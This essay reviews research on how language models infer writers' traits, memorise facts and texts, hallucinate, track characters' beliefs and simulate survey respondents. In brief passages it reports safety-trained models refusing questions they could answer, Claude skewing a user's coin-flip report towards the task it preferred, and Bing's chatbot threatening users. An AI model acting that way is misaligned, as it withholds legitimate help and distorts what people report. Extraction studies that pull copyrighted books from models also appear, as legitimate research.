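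A probe on the model's internal state classified players as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same kind of probe scored 69.3% on a network with random parameters, so the internal state carries some evidence of skill even before training, and training adds considerably to it.

To test whether the model used this estimate, Karvonen took its average internal state in games by strong players and subtracted the average in games by weak ones. Karvonen then added the resulting "skill vector" to the model's state, or subtracted it, while the model played against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess program. The unmodified model won 69.6% of games from the normal starting position. Subtracting the vector cut the win rate to 11.9%, while adding it raised the win rate only to 72.3%.

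Adding the vector made a bigger difference when each game began with 20 random moves. The model won 16.7% of these games without the vector and 43.2% with it. Karvonen suggests that the random opening looked like weak play, so the model predicted weak players' moves even though it could play better. Subtracting the vector might have made the model play worse simply by damaging the network, though over 98% of its moves were still legal. Such damage can't explain why adding the vector made it play better.

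If models infer the source of a text because doing so lowers the loss, then giving them the source should make them infer it less. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, using artificial sentences from 32 grammars. They trained one network on the sentences alone. For the others, half of the training sentences had labels that partly or fully identified the grammar. These networks had a much lower loss when they were given a label at test time, which confirms that knowing the source is useful.

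When given no label, the networks trained on detailed labels did badly on short texts. After five tokens, probes of their internal states identified the grammar no better than chance. Given the first five tokens of a sentence, the network trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time. A network whose labels gave three of the five facts that define a grammar did so 7% of the time, and one whose labels gave all five never did. With 25 tokens or more, the networks did about equally well. So the ability to infer a source from little evidence developed where training required it. Ordinary pre-training mostly requires it too, except where a page carries a byline or username.

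Models trained on real web text get a similar benefit from being given the source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that models learned faster when each page's web address came before its text. Tests with scrambled addresses indicated that the benefit came mainly from grouping pages by source, rather than from information in the address itself.

### Surface style or a person?

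A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that models represent writers. Perhaps a network learns only which words tend to occur together, and "age" or "class" is the researchers' name for a set of these patterns.

Laubrock's results partly support this objection. A classifier using only word frequencies ranked 89% of the chat pairs correctly, better than the typical probe. A probe on the numbers the network starts from, before any processing, reached 85%. Probes trained on newspaper articles did worse than chance on the chats, at about 37%, because there was no general "AI author" signal for them to find, and features that mark AI writing in one kind of text can mark human writing in another.

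Models can also infer the wrong trait from a writer's style. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that six leading models misjudged writers' ages when the formality of the writing suggested the wrong age. The study used only three texts, so it doesn't show how common this error is.

Much of this is compatible with the argument about prediction, since style is evidence about a writer. The objection matters more for the stronger claim that the model has a variable for the trait itself and can apply it where the usual surface cues are missing. High probe accuracy can't settle that claim, but some other experiments can help.

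Desai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise their style while preserving their meaning. On a set of private peer reviews, this reduced how often Opus 5.5 and Argon identified the writer from about 41% to 15%. On research papers, Opus 5.5 fell only from 35% to 31%. This suggests that both models relied heavily on wording in the reviews, while Opus 5.5 relied mostly on content in the papers. Identifying a writer from content need not involve representing a person, since the model may just know who tends to write about which topics.

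Interventions avoid this problem because they change only the model's internal estimate and leave the text the same, so any change in the output must come from the estimate. The chess result is especially useful because strong and weak players write the same move in the same way. With almost no room for style in the notation, the model has to judge skill from the moves themselves.

Another test is whether a trait carries over to a new subject. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that reliable writers resemble one another across topics, as do unreliable ones, and that models learn these two groups. They tested this with artificial arithmetic in which each operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 if its true meaning was addition, and 1 if a writer took it for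 subtraction. Some writers nearly always used the true meanings, and others nearly always used the false ones.

The researchers then introduced new writers whose equations covered only three of the four operators. For the fourth, the network predicted true answers from the writer who had been truthful on the other three, and false answers from the one who had not. A network that had only learned which answers go with which operator could not have made these predictions, since its training data contained no examples of these writers using the fourth operator. The pattern disappeared in a second version of the training data, where no group of writers was truthful on every operator.

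Probes also showed that the network computed both the true and the false answer, whichever writer it was continuing. It seems to have worked out what each group would write and then selected one of those answers. But inferring the writer was easier here than on the web, because each equation began with a token that identified the writer.

The evidence from a real model is weaker. Joshi and colleagues gave Alpaca, a post-trained model, questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe could predict from the question alone whether Alpaca's answer would be true, scoring about 65% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. This was better than guessing but far from reliable.

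Joshi and colleagues then trained Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions, and the share of true answers to the others rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia didn't help, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. But many of the questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer. A model could learn to answer "no" without any notion of a truthful writer. On a different set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the share only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, though training on false ones still cut it to 31%. Joshi and colleagues accept that the shared features might be superficial.

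These experiments support the claim that models hold compact estimates of traits such as opinion, skill or social class, and that altering those estimates changes what the models write. The clearest tests on models without post-training used small, specialised networks, so applying the result to a large base model takes some extrapolation. To represent a whole person, a model would also have to tie many traits to one individual.

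Desai and colleagues found some evidence that a model can work out who is writing when the writer is familiar to it. They gave Opus 5.5 a Reddit username and the name of a forum, asked it to write two comments in that user's style, and then separately asked it who had written them. Among accounts it rated as familiar, it named the intended user at least once for 74 of the 166 it had also identified from real comments, but for only 9 of the 219 it had failed to identify that way. The name alone was apparently enough to produce a recognisable style, although only the model judged the likeness, and a human reader might not have seen it.

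## Why must the same model memorise facts that no single writer knows?

Working out who is writing only partly helps a model predict the next token. Suppose a biography has reached the words "She was born on". The earlier text may show that the author is careful and well informed, in which case a date will follow and will probably be right, but that text gives almost no clue to which date it will be.

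A model that has stored nothing about the woman can at best spread its probability evenly over the days of the year, for a loss of log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. A model that has stored her birthday can bring the loss close to zero. For a ten-digit phone number, the gap is up to 33 bits. A model that has learned seventeenth-century English can guess many of the words in a verse from the King James Bible, but it needs a stored copy to get them all right.

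A model can't fill gaps in its factual knowledge by reasoning. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of the year an institution was founded. General knowledge may narrow this to the five centuries since 1500, but that still leaves about 9 bits of information, which a model has either stored or not. Li tested 93 models of known size on factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, excluding questions whose answers a model could calculate. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters, which accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy between models.

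Newer models were not detectably better at recalling facts than older ones of the same size. For reasoning, however, Li cites an estimate that the ability developers fit into each parameter doubles every three and a half months. This is what we would expect if better training can compress skills but not facts. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name both the field and one real piece of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

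### Why a single sighting can be worth storing

Storing a fact that appears in thousands of documents lowers a model's loss thousands of times. The benefit of storing something the model has seen only once, and may never see again, is less obvious. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a mathematical argument that a model should often store it anyway.

Feldman studies classification, such as naming the animal in a photograph. Each category is a mixture of subtypes (birds in flight, birds half hidden by leaves), of which a few are common and many are rare. In a training set of n examples, some subtypes appear exactly once. A subtype whose true frequency is around 1 in n will probably appear again in new data, so memorising its one example improves accuracy. Other single examples are outliers that will almost never recur, and memorising them doesn't help. A learner can't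 distinguish the two kinds from one example each, so the most accurate policy is to memorise them all rather than lose the useful ones.

Feldman's theorem shows that a learner's expected error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least τ times the number of once-seen examples that it fails to fit, where τ depends only on how the frequencies are distributed and how many examples there are. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subtypes, in which the nth most common subtype is 1/n as frequent as the most common one. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their subtype. With ten equally common categories, failing to fit these examples raises the error rate from about 15% to about 22%.

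Much web text has this long-tailed shape, so the argument plausibly extends to it. If so, a model that could not memorise would do worst on unusual topics and writers, just as Feldman finds that limits on memorising reduce accuracy most for rare subgroups. But the proof covers predicting labels rather than next tokens, and a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), calls it unclear whether such results carry over to typical datasets. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that the benefit may be larger than Feldman's model implies, because a network can combine rare cases it has memorised to handle combinations it has never seen.

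### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much networks can store by training them on short biographies of invented people. They generated up to 20 million people, each with a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Because the details were random, the researchers could calculate how many bits a network must hold to reproduce them as accurately as it did. After seeing each fact 1,000 times in varied wording, networks of many sizes and shapes held about 2 bits per parameter. When they had seen each fact only 100 times, they held about 1 bit per parameter. With some further training, the networks could answer questions about the facts, which shows that they had stored usable knowledge and not just copies of the sentences.

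Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured something simpler in *How much do language models memorize?* and got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained networks of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of random tokens. These strings contain no pattern to learn, so a network can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. As the dataset grew, the total that each network stored rose and then levelled off, and the researchers took that plateau as its capacity. A third experiment, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), used random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. Measured capacity evidently varies with the task and the network.

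Even the higher estimates of a model's capacity are small next to its training data. At 2 bits per parameter, the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 could hold 64 billion bits, or 8 gigabytes. It was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens, so it would have room for about one bit per 93 tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it would have one bit per 51 tokens. These figures assume that results from much smaller networks hold at this size. But knowledge takes far less space than the text that conveys it. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits, which is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

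Morris and colleagues found that networks trained on real text memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. They then stored less about particular passages and got better at predicting new ones. One explanation is that a network that can't hold every passage separately has to store what passages have in common, and the traits writers share are an obvious candidate. Limited capacity thus pushes a model towards general knowledge of writers, although the long tail still favours keeping some particulars.

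Source labels in the training text also help a model store useful facts rather than useless ones. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much useless text, and the networks then stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge, with each fact appearing 100 times in training. Adding a special token, much like a web address, to the start of every useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of two, even though nobody told the networks which source was useful.

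### Text that models reproduce word for word

The most direct evidence that a model has stored a text is that it can reproduce it exactly. The usual test gives a model 50 tokens from a document in its training data and checks whether it continues with the next 50, or about 37 words. Shorter matches can happen because the phrase was easy to guess. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by testing OLMo 2 32B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, on Wikipedia passages from before and after its training. The model got the next 10 tokens right for 7.5% of the passages it had trained on and about 1.8% of those it could not have seen, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memories at that length were predictable text. At 50 tokens, it was right for 0.74% of the passages it had trained on and 0.02% of the others.

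Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticises a study for measuring memorisation too loosely when it reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books from models given extra training. The study counted any match of five words, pooled 100 attempts at each excerpt, and prompted the models with detailed summaries of the text they were supposed to recall. It also found some unbroken runs of hundreds of words, which Cooper accepts as genuine.

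Models memorise some texts far more completely than others. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They counted a passage as memorised if the model would continue it with the exact next 50 tokens at least once in a thousand tries. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model, had memorised about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from a large collection of books, but about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel. It generated a nearly perfect copy of that whole novel from its opening words. Less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel in the same collection, was recoverable from any of the models.

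Repetition probably explains much of this difference, since a famous book appears on the web in many copies and quotations. For example, Microsoft's Phi 4 was trained without whole copyrighted books, yet it could continue a few passages of one such book. Those passages were quotations from the King James Bible, a speech by Barack Obama and similar sources, and they almost certainly appeared elsewhere in its training data.

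Commercial chatbots store long texts too. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments from 2025 that asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 to continue the same Harry Potter novel from its opening. After repeated requests to go on, Gemini reproduced 77% of the book almost word for word, and Grok reproduced 70%. Most of the experiments with other books recovered 10% or less.

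This does not mean that models mostly recite. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared the output of three base models, including Olmo 3 32B, with their complete training data. When the prompt was an everyday sentence, fewer than 1% of the outputs contained a run of 50 or more tokens from the training data. When the prompt was the opening of a training document, 9–14% did, but only 1–2% gave that document's own continuation, so most of the copied text came from other documents. With no prompt, 41% of Olmo 3's outputs contained a long copied run, and most of the longest were coding exercises and program code. These models most readily repeat boilerplate, such as software licences and page templates, which few people would learn by heart.

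### One store of facts for every writer

A model uses the same parameters for every document, so it can use what it learns from one writer when it continues another. Once it has stored that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, it can use the fact in an atlas, a travel blog or a pupil's homework. Storing a separate copy for each kind of writer would waste limited capacity. The model therefore accumulates a combination of knowledge that no individual has ever had. Li has followed one small part of it by asking successive models about an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the contest's name correctly but invented the titles of its challenges. Nine months later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real titles from a single year. A contestant might know those titles, but would not also know the Book of Job, the symptoms of a rare disease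 and the terms of a dozen software licences.

A person's knowledge comes from one life, so what they know about one subject is a good guide to what they know about others. A model's knowledge depends on what people wrote down, how often they wrote it and, more surprisingly, the order in which they put the words.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 additional training on invented facts, such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". The model saw each fact in 30 different wordings, always with the description before the name. It then gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked questions such as who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when asked questions such as who Uriah Hawthorne was. When it had learned a fact with the name first and the question began with the description, it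 assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

The researchers found a similar asymmetry in real knowledge. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. This result is less conclusive, because the contents of GPT-4's training data are secret and the model may have learned in later training to avoid questions about private individuals. Base models, which have had no such training, showed the same pattern.

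The failure probably comes from the training task. It isn't due to faulty logic, since models easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains, a sentence of the form "A is B" trains a left-to-right model to predict B from A, but doesn't directly train it to predict A from B. Famous facts appear in both orders, which hides the problem, but rare facts often appear in only one. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, therefore expect the curse to persist even in models trained on the entire internet. Their remedy is to train on each text a second time with the word order reversed, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity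 Bridge*, changed the training data in another way and raised a small model's success on reversed facts from near zero to 50%.

Such remedies may add a second memory for the reversed fact instead of letting the model use the first in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared ordinary training with methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and have the model fill them in. After ordinary training, Google's Gemma 3 4B scored near 0% on reversed facts, and one of the fill-in methods raised this to 45% on invented celebrities. The gain vanished if training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for. The network's internal representations of a fact and its reverse were about as far apart as those of two unrelated facts. A simple classifier could not pick out the step from one to the other, though they may still be linked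 in a more complicated way.

The essay *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* takes the reversal curse as a sign that models store knowledge by a quite different mechanism from people. The evidence supports a real difference, since someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can usually also say who the first woman in space was. But human recall also depends on direction. Most people find it hard to recite the alphabet backwards, and Berglund and colleagues leave open whether people have a milder form of the curse. A person may also have thought about the fact while learning it, whereas ordinary training puts facts into a model's long-term storage without any such step.

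### The pressure to guess

When a model has not stored a person's birthday, its best prediction spreads the probability evenly over 365 days, which accurately reflects its ignorance. But drawing from those probabilities produces one definite date, just as the support reply had to name a device. In the training text, "She was born on" is seldom followed by anything other than a definite answer, because people who don't know a birthday seldom write those words.

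*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) works out how often calibrated models must get arbitrary facts wrong. Arbitrary facts are those that no pattern in the data can reveal, and models are calibrated, roughly, if they produce statements about as often as their probabilities warrant. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) develops the argument and gives the example that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

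The Good–Turing estimate, a standard rule in statistics, links the two percentages. The share of a sample made up of items seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If you catch 100 butterflies and 20 are the only one of their species in your catch, the next butterfly has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. Similarly, if a fifth of birthdays appeared only once in training, about a fifth of the birthdays the model will have to supply never appeared at all. The model can only guess these, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

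*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also connects the problem to an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can be used as an imperfect judge by accepting statements whose probability is above some cut-off. A model that rarely generated errors would therefore judge well, and a model's error rate when generating is at least roughly twice its error rate when judging. If nothing in the training data distinguishes the true date from the false ones, a model can't judge dates reliably, and therefore can't generate them reliably. This holds even if every sentence in the training data is true.

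Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for models to invent facts that appear repeatedly, such as the titles of well-known books, or to get arithmetic wrong, so those errors need other explanations. Their argument also concerns models that predict text faithfully, and post-training can change that aim. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing then never lowers the score, so training on that score encourages it. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right, and training can teach it to say "I don't know" otherwise.

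That lesson is hard to teach precisely, because the model has to distinguish the facts it has stored from those it has not. Li estimates that models with heavy safety training can score tens of percentage points lower because they decline questions they could have answered. A chatbot's "I don't know" is therefore weak evidence about what its parameters contain.

### Writing as someone who knows less

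When a language model writes as a child who has never heard of Ulaanbaatar, it must give the name a low probability despite having memorised it. The model has to imitate the child's real ignorance, and the same is true when it writes as a novice or a doctor in 1850.

Two of the small networks in the previous section did something similar. The arithmetic network of Joshi and colleagues stopped giving true answers when it continued an untruthful writer's text, and Karvonen's chess model played below its ability after a random opening. In both cases, though, the training data contained a lot of writing by the kind of person the network had to imitate.

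Children and people from past centuries are likely to be harder for a model to imitate. Children publish little, and adults write most of the text in children's voices. Old books and newspapers are plentiful, but a prompt such as "You are a London physician in 1850" doesn't resemble anything a physician wrote in 1850. To a model that infers the writer from the text, the prompt is strong evidence of a present-day author who is pretending, and such authors make mistakes. If a base model has the physician say that bacteria cause cholera, it might be accurately predicting a historical novelist's mistake.

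Small leaks also add up over a conversation. If 2% of a model's answers revealed later knowledge, an interview of 50 questions would expose it 64% of the time. But asking the physician about antibiotics would catch only the crudest leaks. A character who claims not to know every discovery made after 1850, and nothing else, is still relying on a modern list of dates. Real six-year-olds get sums wrong in characteristic ways, so a persona that gives random wrong answers conceals what the model knows without resembling a child. A convincing test has to compare the persona's mistakes with those of real people. For historical figures, training a model only on text from before the chosen date also avoids the problem, because the model then has no later knowledge to hide.

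## How does a model change voice, and how faithful are the voices?

Most documents contain more than one voice. A news report quotes a minister and then the minister's critics, and someone in a long forum thread may post again forty replies later. Each time the speaker changes, a model has to switch to what it has inferred about the new speaker and keep what it has inferred about the others in case they return.

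Fiction is more complicated because one author writes every line, yet the characters still have to differ. Marks and colleagues give the example of a very short story completed by the base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a senior job, unaware that he has been seeking it for months. He gives her a lukewarm reference that leaves her little chance of getting it.

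For the story to make sense, Linda has to act on a false belief about David while David acts on what he knows. If Linda knew what David knows, she would have no reason to ask him. The words "What she didn't know" belong to the author rather than to either character, and the author uses them to alert the reader that the secret will matter. Still, rivalry over a promotion is a stock plot, and a model might reproduce it without representing what either character believes.

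A second demonstration shows how much a model's voice depends on formatting. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, a post-trained model, the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats", but left out the markers that normally show where a user's message begins and ends. The model continued the sentence as if it were text inside a Jupyter notebook, a file in which programmers keep code and notes. It closed a quotation mark and added brackets and settings, including a version number for the programming language Python, rather than writing a poem.

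This prediction is reasonable because a bare request for a cat poem probably appears more often in programmers' files, as a test message for a chatbot, than in ordinary prose. Marks and colleagues report that without the chat markers, post-trained models usually continue text much as base models do. The markers are therefore among the clues a model uses to predict whose text comes next, and that writer may be a piece of software.

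### Keeping track of who believes what

Psychologists have a standard test of whether a child understands that other people can be wrong. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used similar stories to look for representations of characters' beliefs inside Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small post-trained model. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other.

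After each story, the researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". They then trained probes on the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some probes predicted whether the statement was true in the story, and others predicted whether Noor believed it. Many heads held information about the truth. Most held none about Noor's belief, but probes on a small group of heads in the middle layers could predict it with over 80% accuracy.

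The model made poor use of this information. With two answers to choose from, it identified the character's belief 95% of the time when the character had seen the change, but only 33% of the time when the character had missed it. It mostly chose what was true in the story, regardless of what the character had seen. The researchers then shifted the heads' output in the direction that marked a statement as believed by the character but false in the story. Accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on false beliefs and fell from 95% to 85% on true ones. Random shifts had almost no effect.

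The share of stories for which Mistral got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%, so the shift did more than replace one bias with another. In a second model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, that share rose only from 37% to 38%, even though accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%. Without such a shift, OpenAI's much larger GPT-4 got 98% of these false-belief questions right, but only 53% when it had to infer a character's belief from what the character did.

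In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out how a larger model finds the answer. They mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and we ask the model what Carla believes the cup contains. It reaches its answer in three steps.

1. As it reads the story, the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup next to the mark for the second drink.
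2. At the end of the question, it looks back for the place where the marks for Carla and the cup occur together, and retrieves "second drink".
3. It then looks back again, this time for the word that carries the mark "second drink", and finds "coffee".

To test this account, the researchers ran the model on another story, with the characters in the opposite order and different drinks, where the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They then copied the model's internal state at the last token of that run into the original run. Copying from a late layer made the model answer "tea", but copying from an earlier layer (34 to 52) made it answer "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The account predicts this because at that stage the copied state means "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

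In the simplest stories, neither character sees what the other does, so a record of who did what is enough to answer the question. The researchers also tested stories that say one character can watch the other. In those, the model creates another mark for the link between the two characters and uses it to add the watched character's actions to the watcher's beliefs. The experiments covered short, regular stories that the models had answered correctly, so they show how belief tracking works when it succeeds. A similar lookup would let a model recover what it had inferred about a forum user when the username appears again, though these experiments didn't test that.

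### The simulator and its characters

A model that records both Linda's belief and David's need not share either. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) builds on a distinction between simulator and simulacra that a writer known as janus drew in 2022. The simulator is the base model together with the procedure that draws tokens from it, and the simulacra are the characters in the resulting text. On this account, the characters have beliefs and aims in the sense that Hamlet does, while the simulator has none of its own. Marks and colleagues describe a similar view, in which the model directs its characters no more than the laws of physics direct people.

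The distinction changes what an observer can conclude from a model's output. Karvonen's chess model played badly after a random opening, which revealed little about how well it could play. The same applies to character. In early 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot reported that it threatened them or declared its love for them. According to Shanahan and colleagues, a base model has no true voice to uncover, and these users had drawn out another character, of a kind common in the fiction the model was trained on, rather than the system's real personality.

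Shanahan and colleagues think the model's predictions reflect a superposition of all the characters that could have produced the text so far, which corresponds to p(a | text) in the mixture formula. They compare the model to an improvising actor who finds out who the character is as the scene goes on. They consider the term "role play" slightly wrong because it suggests an actor who has studied one part in advance.

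Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object and then answers yes or no about it. A chatbot told to think of an object without naming it doesn't choose one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and each answer narrows the set of objects that fit. If the user gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names one that fits. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. If the chatbot had chosen an object at the start, both replies would have named it.

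The test can show that the model hadn't chosen an object in advance, but not that it had. If eight objects still fit and the model gives them equal probability, two attempts will name the same object one time in eight. If the model strongly favours "elephant", nearly every attempt will name an elephant, even though the model never chose one. The result also depends on the chatbot having nowhere to record an object out of the user's sight. Shanahan and colleagues point out that it could write the object down in a hidden monologue, and current chatbots that reason before they reply can do this.

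When a model reads a real forum post, one particular person wrote it, and the model's probabilities over possible writers measure what it can't tell from the text. When the model generates a post, no such person exists. Similarly, a model that writes a detective story one token at a time may produce four chapters of clues that fit three different murderers, with nothing to settle which of them did it. Shanahan and colleagues use superposition to describe this behaviour and take no position on whether the network represents the candidate characters internally.

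### Do the voices run together?

A model may not keep its characters fully separate. In the essay *The Bleeding Mind*, Adele Lopez argues that ordinary writing teaches models to let information leak from one character to another. In her example, Alice announces that she will bake a cake, Bob suddenly feels guilty about the omelette he had that morning, and Alice opens the fridge. Bob's private thought wouldn't affect what a real Alice says next, but in a story it implies that the eggs are gone, because writers leave out most details that don't matter. A model predicting the text therefore uses Bob's thought to predict Alice's words. Lopez thinks such shortcuts make it harder for a model to learn to keep the characters' knowledge apart.

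The model makes no mistake in this example. Alice will be surprised by the empty fridge, as she should be, and the model has only learned from Bob's thought what she will find. It would be a leak if Alice blamed Bob's omelette before she opened the door. One reader objected that the essay gives no examples of such mistakes, and another replied that they appear in FANToM, a test of how well models track beliefs in conversation. Zhu and colleagues' results also support Lopez's view, since Mistral regularly gave characters knowledge that only the reader had. GPT-4 rarely made this mistake on the same questions, which suggests that it depends partly on a model's ability.

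Lopez extends the argument to chatbots. She suggests that the model guesses what the user wants, and that the Assistant then acts on the guess as though it were a fact. For example, it may assume that a programmer is using a particular software library. The same reader objected that the Assistant can see the whole conversation, so nothing hidden can leak. Lopez answered that the guess itself leaks, when it ought to stay separate from what the Assistant knows. This is possible, but a merely overconfident chatbot would behave the same way.

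A coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues provides clearer evidence that voices can mix. They wrote a user message in which a coin flip decides whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 will be asked to solve a probability problem about dice (heads) or write a script for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). The message breaks off just before the user reports the result. Claude continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, with different tasks and the sides swapped, Claude gave more probability to the side that led to the task it preferred. The base model it came from typically gave each side about 50%.

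The user is reporting a coin toss, so the Assistant's preferences shouldn't affect the result. They affected it only after post-training. So at least in this case, the model mixed the voices because of post-training rather than the web text that Lopez blames.

### Simulated survey respondents

Surveys let researchers compare a model's voices with the people they are meant to represent. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) wrote a short first-person description of each of a set of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a major survey of US voters. The descriptions included facts such as race, gender, age, party and political ideology. The researchers then added "In 2016, I voted for" and recorded which of the two main candidates GPT-3, a base model, gave the higher probability.

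The model's choice matched the participant's own report 85% of the time for the 2012 election, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020, which was after its training data ended in 2019. Tetrachoric correlations, which estimate how strongly two tendencies are related when each is recorded only as yes or no, were between 0.90 and 0.94.

Much of this success probably came from the lines about party and ideology. The match was 97% among strong partisans, but assuming that people vote for their own party would presumably do almost as well. The match among independents who lean towards neither party was 59%, 62% and 53% in the three elections, and the correlation in 2020 was only 0.02. Argyle and colleagues note that such voters are hard for anyone to predict. The model also misjudged the overall result by up to six percentage points, giving Donald Trump 47.2% in 2020 when 41.2% of the participants had voted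 for him.

In a second test, which relied less on party loyalty, GPT-3 listed four words describing Democrats or Republicans, as people had done in an earlier survey. Judges thought a human had written 61.2% of GPT-3's lists, about the same as the 61.7% for the human lists. They were slightly worse at guessing the writer's political leaning from GPT-3's lists, getting 52.8% right compared with 60.1% for the human lists. Guessing at random would get 33% right.

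Argyle and colleagues claimed to reproduce groups, not individuals, but several companies now sell "digital twins", models given detailed information about a particular person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested digital twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions, then compared its answers to new questions with the person's own. In the table below, an accuracy of 1 means identical answers. On a scale from 1 to 7, an answer one point off scores 0.833.

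| What the answers were based on | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4.1 with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4.1 with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4.1 with over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins built from the 500 answers were not significantly more accurate than twins built from demographic facts such as age, income and party. The answers helped more with ranking people, for example by how likely they were to share the article, but the correlation of 0.2 was weak. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of GPT-4.1 with no persona than to those of the person it was meant to copy. Twins correctly answered factual questions that their originals got wrong, an example of the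 leaking knowledge discussed in the previous section. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

An earlier study of twins built from two-hour interviews had reported much higher correlations. Peng and colleagues explain that the earlier study compared each person's answers across questions, while their own compared answers to each question across people. Suppose nearly everyone likes holidays and dislikes parking fines. A twin that always gave the average answer would correlate well with most people across these questions, but it couldn't identify the few who don't mind parking fines.

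People's answers are also hard to predict by other methods. Peng and colleagues trained a standard statistical program on the same background information and up to 650 other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Its average correlation stayed below 0.29. Without any such answers, the twins did as well as the program did with answers from about 180 participants. A correlation of 0.2 is therefore closer to the practical maximum than it looks, at least with this background information.

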